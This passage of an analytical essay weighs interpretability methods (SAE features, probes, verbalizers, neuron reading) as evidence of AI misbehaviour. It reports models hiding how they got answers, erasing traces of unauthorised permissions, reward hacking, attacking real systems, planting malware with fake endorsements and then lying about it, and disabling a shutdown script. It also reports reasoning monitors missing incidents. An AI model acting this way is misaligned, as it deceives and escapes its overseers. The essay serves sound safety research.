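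The excuse is a harder case. Anthropic's researchers think the features for rationalising theft and following orders suggest that the model saw its own explanation as somewhat disingenuous. But if the search was an accident, "I didn't mean to" was true. People say similar things whether or not they are sincere, and a feature for excuses could be active in both cases. Using a true statement about the search to justify keeping the answer would be disingenuous. To show that the features track that disingenuousness, researchers would need transcripts in which a model sees an answer by accident, says so, and reports it.

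The episode as a whole comes close to showing that the model was reasoning about how to deceive. It had the exact answer, did not disclose how it got that answer, and chose a margin of error based on how it would look. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the model's actions and written reasoning. The features are consistent with that account, but by themselves they support only the claim that the model represented cheating and suspicion.

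Internal evidence matters more in the system card's other cover-up, where an early version of the model used a workaround to get permissions it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces. The model wrote that the clean-up was for tidiness, which Anthropic calls technically plausible. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbalizer described it as avoiding detection. The features therefore favour concealment over tidiness as the explanation. However, the model had already called its plan "sneaky", and code that erases itself resembles malware regardless of why it was written, so the features might be responding to the code. Researchers could test this by comparing the activations with those on clean-up code from ordinary maintenance work.

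Anthropic found such cover-ups in only a few cases, all from early versions of the model, and did not observe them in the final version.

### Feature monitoring becomes routine, then gives way to probes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it published the Mythos Preview card. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post about the new model's system card, the company used the same monitoring procedure and found a few cases of reward hacking and hardcoding (writing a fixed answer into a program instead of computing it).

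A feature labelled "framing, spin, and deceptive misrepresentation" was active when Opus 4.7 changed an answer after a user wrongly objected to it, and also when a prompt asked the model to pose as a different model. The same label covers three possibilities. In the first case, the model may have stated something it represented as false, or it may have become unsure of the answer. In the second, the prompt gave the model a cue to pretend.

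Anthropic judged that none of these cases was unusually concerning compared with earlier Claude models. The blog post warns that readers tend to accept results from a routine tool at face value, but would examine results from an experimental tool more carefully. The warning is fair because nine days is too short for much new evidence about false alarms to have appeared.

By June 2026, SAE features were no longer the main tool. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes using trained probes to monitor for concerns such as dishonesty, reward hacking and particular emotions. The probes ran on every transcript during most of post-training, rather than on periodic samples. For the concerning transcripts, a Claude-based investigator used other tools, mainly a verbalizer, to look for places where the model's internal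 state seemed inconsistent with its stated reasoning. As before, the researchers did not use the scores as a direct training signal.

Telling an investigator to look for inconsistencies makes it more likely to find them, including false ones. Verbalizers' descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and Anthropic cautions that the descriptions show at most that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The same caution applies to SAE features.

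A probe can be useful even if its label seems wrong. One probe, for "feeling bored", flagged a transcript in which the model found a reference solution to its coding task, deliberately matched it, and didn't mention this in its report to the user. Nobody had expected that probe to find reward hacking, and the flag is not enough to conclude that the model cheated because it was bored.

The Mythos 5 researchers also report that they tried to measure grader awareness with SAE features but could not. Grader awareness means that the model represents the fact that something will score its work and perhaps considers how to please it. Verbalizers found this awareness in many transcripts from some coding environments, and probes built from contrasting prompts were also more active there.

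The researchers suggest that they didn't find SAE features for grader awareness either because their SAEs lack them or because their procedure for interpreting features isn't good enough to recognise them. Either could happen because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. "The buyer must not learn about the failed tests" does too. The researchers think more targeted training data might help. If they had relied on SAE features alone, they might have concluded that grader awareness was absent.

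### What Mythos 5 believed about the internet

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 attacked real targets while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

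In July, Anthropic concluded from such statements that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have drawn so firm a conclusion from the models' statements alone. The new assessment still relied mainly on reading the models' actions and written reasoning, but added other tests. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written that results were likely to be from real systems about 1% of the time.

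The researchers also edited the transcript where the model was about to commit to its most harmful plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

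SAE features were not among the primary tools for examining the model's internal state. The researchers used verbalizers and a method called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation vector resembles the average vector that comes before a given word. The results were:

| Internal signal | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens: words such as "perhaps" while Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
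| Verbalizer: "this is real" while Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
| Verbalizer: rationalisation while Mythos 5 answered that it was doing no harm | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given |
| Verbalizer: rationalisation while an internal research model continued its attack | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | None found when the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped |

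Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. "Weakly" seems right, because the signal of uncertainty was only about 1.4 times as common as in the matched text. The 19% is more striking, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how often the verbalizer would produce "this is real" for a convincing simulation. Anthropic also gives an innocent explanation for the signs of rationalisation. The model was writing an argument that it was safe to continue, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

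The comparison for the research model is a good idea, but the comparison group may be small. The 210 answers came from 225 in which the model wrote that it would not attack a real target. If the comparison group was only the other 15, it would contain no hits about half the time even if the true rate were 5%.

Despite these problems, there is a strong case for monitoring a model's internal activations. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor that uses activations might avoid this error. However, a signal that appears in only a fifth of the relevant actions and has an unknown false-alarm rate is far from reliable.

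Anthropic trusts evidence from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about interpretability results, which depend on implementation details and leave more room for interpretation. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed.

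### A separate incident in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 misbehaved in the institute's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the internet access was deliberate in this case. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that researchers found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5.

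One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. When a user identified the code as malware, the agent removed the evidence from the project's history and claimed to have included the code by accident, The Record reports. The agent then arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look independent, according to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning.

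By contrast, Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence in the four incidents it assessed in September, which do not include the one AISI describes. The behaviour AISI describes is stronger evidence of deliberate deception than any feature activation in the Mythos Preview card, because the false explanation and the timing of the endorsements make sense only as ways to mislead someone.

But AISI was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A deception feature would be little help here, because it could be equally active whether the model thought it was deceiving a real developer or a character in an exercise, just as it could be active on both a spy novel and the pump report. Investigators would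 need a signal that distinguishes real from simulated surroundings, and the September assessment shows how weak such signals can be.

### What outsiders can't check

With Google's public SAEs, anyone can run new text through the model and check whether a feature behaves as its label suggests. Outsiders can't do this with the features in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model, and many of the analyses used early versions that even those partners don't have.

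For the features it discusses, Anthropic shows some of the passages that activated them most strongly and the output tokens they promote. Readers can use these to catch an obviously wrong label, but not to tell whether a feature is also active on harmless text or misses half the cases it should detect. Anthropic's description of the SAE also omits the dictionary size, the average number of active features and the reconstruction error, so readers can't tell how much of the model's state the features cover.

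The description of the monitoring pipeline doesn't include the numbers needed to judge how well it works. These are the most important:

- **The calibration set.** The card does not describe the texts in the set, so readers can't tell how closely they match the training transcripts.
- **The number of transcripts at each step.** If people found 20 real problems, each flag means far more if the pipeline flagged 40 transcripts than if it flagged 10,000.
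- **The missed cases.** To estimate these, researchers would have to read a random sample of transcripts that the features did not flag.
- **The unselected episodes.** The published examples are a few out of many more. Readers don't see how often the guilt feature was active when a model emptied files because a user had asked it to.

Claude models also did much of the sorting. A Claude-based filter may have the same blind spots as the model it monitors, for example by classifying the same excuses as valid.

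*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* describes an unusual form of review, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment assessment for Opus 4.7, along with relevant internal discussions, and published the model's response. Mythos Preview wrote that the draft was a fair summary, but noted that the time pressure was real and that questions remained about the results on evaluation awareness. The response helps show whether the draft matched the researchers' own views, but it is not an independent check on the features, because both the reviewer and the evidence came from Anthropic.

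Most outside reviewers have only the published documents, so they can identify missing numbers but can't supply them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares the transparency and verifiability of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and was not intended to evaluate the models themselves.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has a better opportunity to judge the internal evidence. Anthropic has agreed to let it investigate the four incidents from the September assessment for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The additional transcripts matter most here because they could show how often the same signals appear when a model has done nothing wrong.

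## Whether other methods confirm what features suggest

When an early version of Mythos Preview removed the traces of its workaround, its activation vectors gave Anthropic two pieces of evidence that it was avoiding detection: active features for strategic manipulation and a description from an activation verbalizer. The description adds less to the evidence from the features the more often the two methods are wrong about the same transcripts.

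### What agreement is worth

Suppose a deception feature flags 50% of dishonest pump reports and 5% of honest ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 10, and a second method has the same two rates. If the methods' errors are independent, a report that both flag has a likelihood ratio of 10 × 10 = 100. If the second method flags exactly the same reports as the feature, the ratio stays at 10.

Most real pairs of methods fall somewhere in between. The total is the feature's own ratio times a correction, which covers only reports the feature has already flagged:

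total = 10 × (share of flagged dishonest reports that the second method also flags) / (share of flagged honest reports that it also flags)

Here are three invented cases, for an investigator who starts with a 20% chance that the report is dishonest:

| Errors | Second method agrees, dishonest reports | Second method agrees, honest reports | Total ratio | Chance of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
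| Independent | 50% | 5% | 100 | 96% |
| Partly shared | 60% | 30% | 20 | 83% |
| Identical | 100% | 100% | 10 | 71% |

The share in the third column matters most, but few people measure it. Measuring it requires honest reports that the feature wrongly flags, and a collection of 200 honest reports would contain only about ten of them.

If the feature flags the report but the second method doesn't, the chance of dishonesty falls from 71% to about 57%, assuming the two methods' errors are independent. An investigator who cites the second method only when it agrees with the feature will therefore overstate the evidence for dishonesty.

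An SAE, a linear probe and a verbalizer applied to the same token at the same layer all take the same vector as input. A probe can still reveal an error that comes from the SAE's dictionary, such as absorption, because it doesn't use the dictionary. But suppose the vector at "reliably" represents deception because the user had complained about a competitor's fraud. All three methods may then indicate deception, which would accurately describe the vector but wouldn't prove that the model was lying.

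Evidence from outside the vector is less likely to repeat such a mistake. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The effect of that change is stronger evidence about the model's motive than three internal methods all detecting "resisting shutdown" would have been.

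The same post lists "decorrelated evidence" among the advantages of interpretability. Activations can reveal something that a transcript doesn't show, so examining both provides better evidence than examining either one twice.

### Linear probes against features

A linear probe is the easiest check on a feature, and it often detects the concept better than the feature does. Probes beat SAEs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, but the benchmark's data suits probes well because every concept in it is a direction.

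Results on real text also favour ordinary probes over probes on SAE features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification datasets. They chose four conditions in which SAE features might have helped: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, mislabelled examples, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods didn't consistently improve the results.

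In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting harmful requests. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where probes restricted to a few SAE features did noticeably worse. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team had expected the SAE probes to be more robust on new data because they used only a few interpretable features.

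An investigator who already knows which concept to look for has little reason to search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for it. For example, someone with 200 dishonest and 200 honest test reports should train a probe on them instead of looking for a feature labelled "deception".

Defenders of SAEs usually reply that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can't use one to discover that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or place, or that the model is pursuing a hidden goal. Nanda and colleagues credit SAEs with helping to find both, and call them a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery. They advise building a dataset once there is something specific to study.

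The reply is a good one, but it reduces the feature activation to a source of hypotheses for the probe to test. That test depends on the examples used to train the probe. If an investigator trains the probe on passages where the feature was active, it will learn to reproduce the feature's activations, including the errors. The same problem arises if the investigator uses one set of contrastive pairs both to choose the feature and to train the probe. If the dishonest reports in those pairs all contain more sales language than the honest ones, both methods can detect sales language, and their agreement would not be evidence that either detects dishonesty.

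### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) shows how far a simple probe can go. Goodfire, an interpretability company, obtained a direction from simple synthetic examples of code by a difference in means:

v = (average vector on examples with cheating) − (average vector on examples without)

A vector's score is how far it extends along v. Neither a dictionary nor an automatic label is involved.

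To find out what the direction represents, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another describes a machine learning system that cheated by hiding information in an almost imperceptible signal. Neither resembles the training examples much, so the direction apparently represents cheating or gaming a measure in general.

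But both passages are about cheating, and the probe responds to the subject as well as the act, just as a deception feature responds to spy novels. Agreement between a reward-hacking probe and a "cheating" feature therefore wouldn't show whether a model was cheating or reading about it.

Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases missed by monitors that read the written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. Its broad description of reward hacking includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory.

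A probe's flags are more often right when the behaviour it detects is common. Deliberate concealment is much rarer than the behaviour in these benchmarks, so a probe that works well on them could still produce mostly false alarms when used to detect concealment.

### Descriptions in ordinary words

An activation verbalizer describes an activation in a paragraph instead of a list of features. The version Anthropic uses is half of a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced this kind of autoencoder. Like an SAE, the autoencoder compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text.

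The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the vector takes the place of one token's initial vector in that prompt. A second copy, cut off at the layer under study, is the reconstructor. It reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training lowers the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original vector, scaled to length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same vector and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

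This score doesn't depend on whether the description is true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. The pair recovers 30% to 40% of the variance in the vectors after training on the summaries alone, and 60% to 80% after full training. The remaining variance is not recovered from the description, so a description that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence that the vector contains none.

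The two copies might develop a private code that hides meaning in the choice or order of words. To test this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Invented details and repeated ones

Verbalizers make things up. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims usually had some connection to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

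The researchers give more weight to claims that recur across tokens. They compared the descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more often true. This is probably because an invented detail arises partly by chance in a single description, while information the model carries is present in many neighbouring vectors. If an invented detail had a 10% chance of appearing in each description, independently of the others, it would appear in at least five out of ten only about once in 600 cases. A real theme with a 60% chance would do so 83% of the time.

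Neighbouring vectors are not independent, so the true advantage is smaller. If the verbalizer tends to wrongly describe sales language as an attempt to mislead, for example, it can repeat that error at every token of the pump report. These tests also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They don't measure how often claims about the model itself are right, such as that it "wants to avoid detection".

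Verbalizer descriptions generally agreed with the active SAE features, although the agreement is hard to measure because the descriptions are more specific. This agreement gives some protection against each method's weaknesses, since a wrong feature label and a detail invented by the verbalizer are unlikely to match by chance. However, the verbalizer is a language model and can add its own inferences. Given a vector that represents "failed tests" and "report for a buyer", it might write "hiding the failures" because that is plausible. SAEs and probes perform much simpler calculations, so they are less able to add such an inference.

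In the paper's most convincing cases, the researchers also found evidence of another kind. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

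In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. An investigator who saw only a deception feature at that token might have concluded that the model planned to deceive. The timing fits better with the model detecting the mismatch as it wrote. An attribution graph supported this interpretation because features for "ends in 91" from the model's own earlier calculation outweighed those for the tool's result.

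### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested verbalizers most thoroughly on evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Nobody can check this suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower it. For each transcript, they took verbalizer descriptions at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

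By this measure, 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work showed evaluation awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure, and steering it away lowered the measure, on all six evaluations where the researchers tried both. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic never raised the measure, though several of the drops were within the noise.

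Three different changes had the predicted effect, which is better evidence than a single comparison. This evidence supports relative claims, such as that one evaluation arouses more suspicion than another. The absolute numbers are much less informative, since checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised them. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer detected less awareness than the model's written reasoning showed, apparently because few of the randomly chosen tokens were near the relevant sentences.

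For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system card gives verbalizer results by turn:

| Verbalizer's evidence of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Signs | 7.6% |

Counting the ambiguous turns would raise the rate from 7.6% to 17.0%, so the result depends heavily on how the grader treats borderline descriptions. Rates per turn also can't be compared with rates per transcript. If 7.6% of turns showed signs that the model suspected a test, independently of each other, 55% of ten-turn transcripts would contain at least one such turn. The figures strongly suggest that the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so, but they don't establish how often.

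### Where a verbalizer succeeded and an SAE did not

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two methods as tools for discovery, supposedly the strength of SAEs. Other researchers had given a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive. It had learned from invented documents that the models that score answers during training share biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it exploited those biases and concealed that it did so. An automated investigator had to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

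With a verbalizer, the investigator could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in any setup. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The researchers had trained the SAE on general text without the invented documents, so it lacked a feature for something rare, as with the missing boroughs of London.

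The comparison is complicated because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own weights also contained that motive. When it wrote about known biases of scoring models, it may have drawn on the vector or on its own weights. Either source is fine for discovering what the model has learned, but the text is evidence that the model was thinking about the biases at that token only if the verbalizer read them from the vector.

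A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each vector it describes, so covering a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and probes can screen the whole transcript, and a verbalizer can then examine the passages they flag. But the verbalizer will never examine passages that the screening method should have flagged but didn't.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The lens works without a dictionary or a second language model. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here record how a small change in each number of an activation vector would change what the model computes later. The method averages these tables over many token positions to get one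 fixed matrix per layer, then uses that matrix to translate a vector into words from the model's vocabulary.

Some positions contribute very noisy slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activation vectors, computes a table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

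The lens isn't subject to absorption or bad automatic labels, so its agreement with a feature is stronger evidence than agreement from another SAE. But it can only show words in the vocabulary, such as "conceal", so it can show at most pieces of a thought like "the buyer must not learn about the failed tests". And because it reads the same vector as the SAE, it can't show whose concealment the word refers to.

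### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers train SAEs because superposition is supposed to make a model's own neurons unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire researchers in November 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for this.

Some of that evidence came from Cammarata's own work with Chris Olah. They had described an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing "car" there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. The last layer of the same model, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that start responding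 to things associated with what they already detect. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each end as a pole. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says that these shares depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weak activations someone examines.

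Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide experiments to go with the argument. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Automated research agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model could:

- tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy;
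- simulate strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off;
- write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is the most impressive result, because a vague description wouldn't restore the model's predictions. The 95% figure is less impressive, because it comes from a comparison with random text, and many SAE labels also score well on that test.

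If Tigges and colleagues are right, reading neurons instead of SAE features avoids several weaknesses of SAE evidence. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change with the random seed used to train an SAE, and two investigators studying the same model will look at the same neurons. Nor has an SAE's training objective merged neighbouring neurons or limited how many can be active.

SAE features could still be meaningful even if every neuron is readable. Neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, where a single direction can carry information from many neurons that an SAE or a probe may detect. But the results weaken the assumption that an SAE's dictionary is the natural list of a model's concepts, which disagreements between training runs had already put in doubt.

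Even if individual neurons were easy to interpret, they would not settle what an activation shows about reasoning. The *Titanic* neuron that Cammarata gives as an example also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to other landmarks. A neuron that detects deception could be equally active on the spy novel and the pump report. A neuron is somewhat more independent confirmation of a feature than a second SAE is, but the neuron and the feature are still connected if the neuron's output is part of the SAE's input vector.

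### How the laboratories' priorities have moved

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says the Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress mainly by how well they reconstructed vectors at a given sparsity. The team calls relying on this measure a tactical mistake, because nobody could say what a somewhat lower error was good for. It learned more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. The team cut back its work on SAEs because they didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, and it now recommends trying prompts, steering and probes first.

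Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities a year later (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

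Neither team has concluded that internal evidence is unnecessary, and Lindsey attributes the change to a growing need for it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's investigators have so far relied on written reasoning to interpret ambiguous features. If models write down less of the reasoning that matters, investigators will need internal signals more often and will have less outside evidence to check them against.
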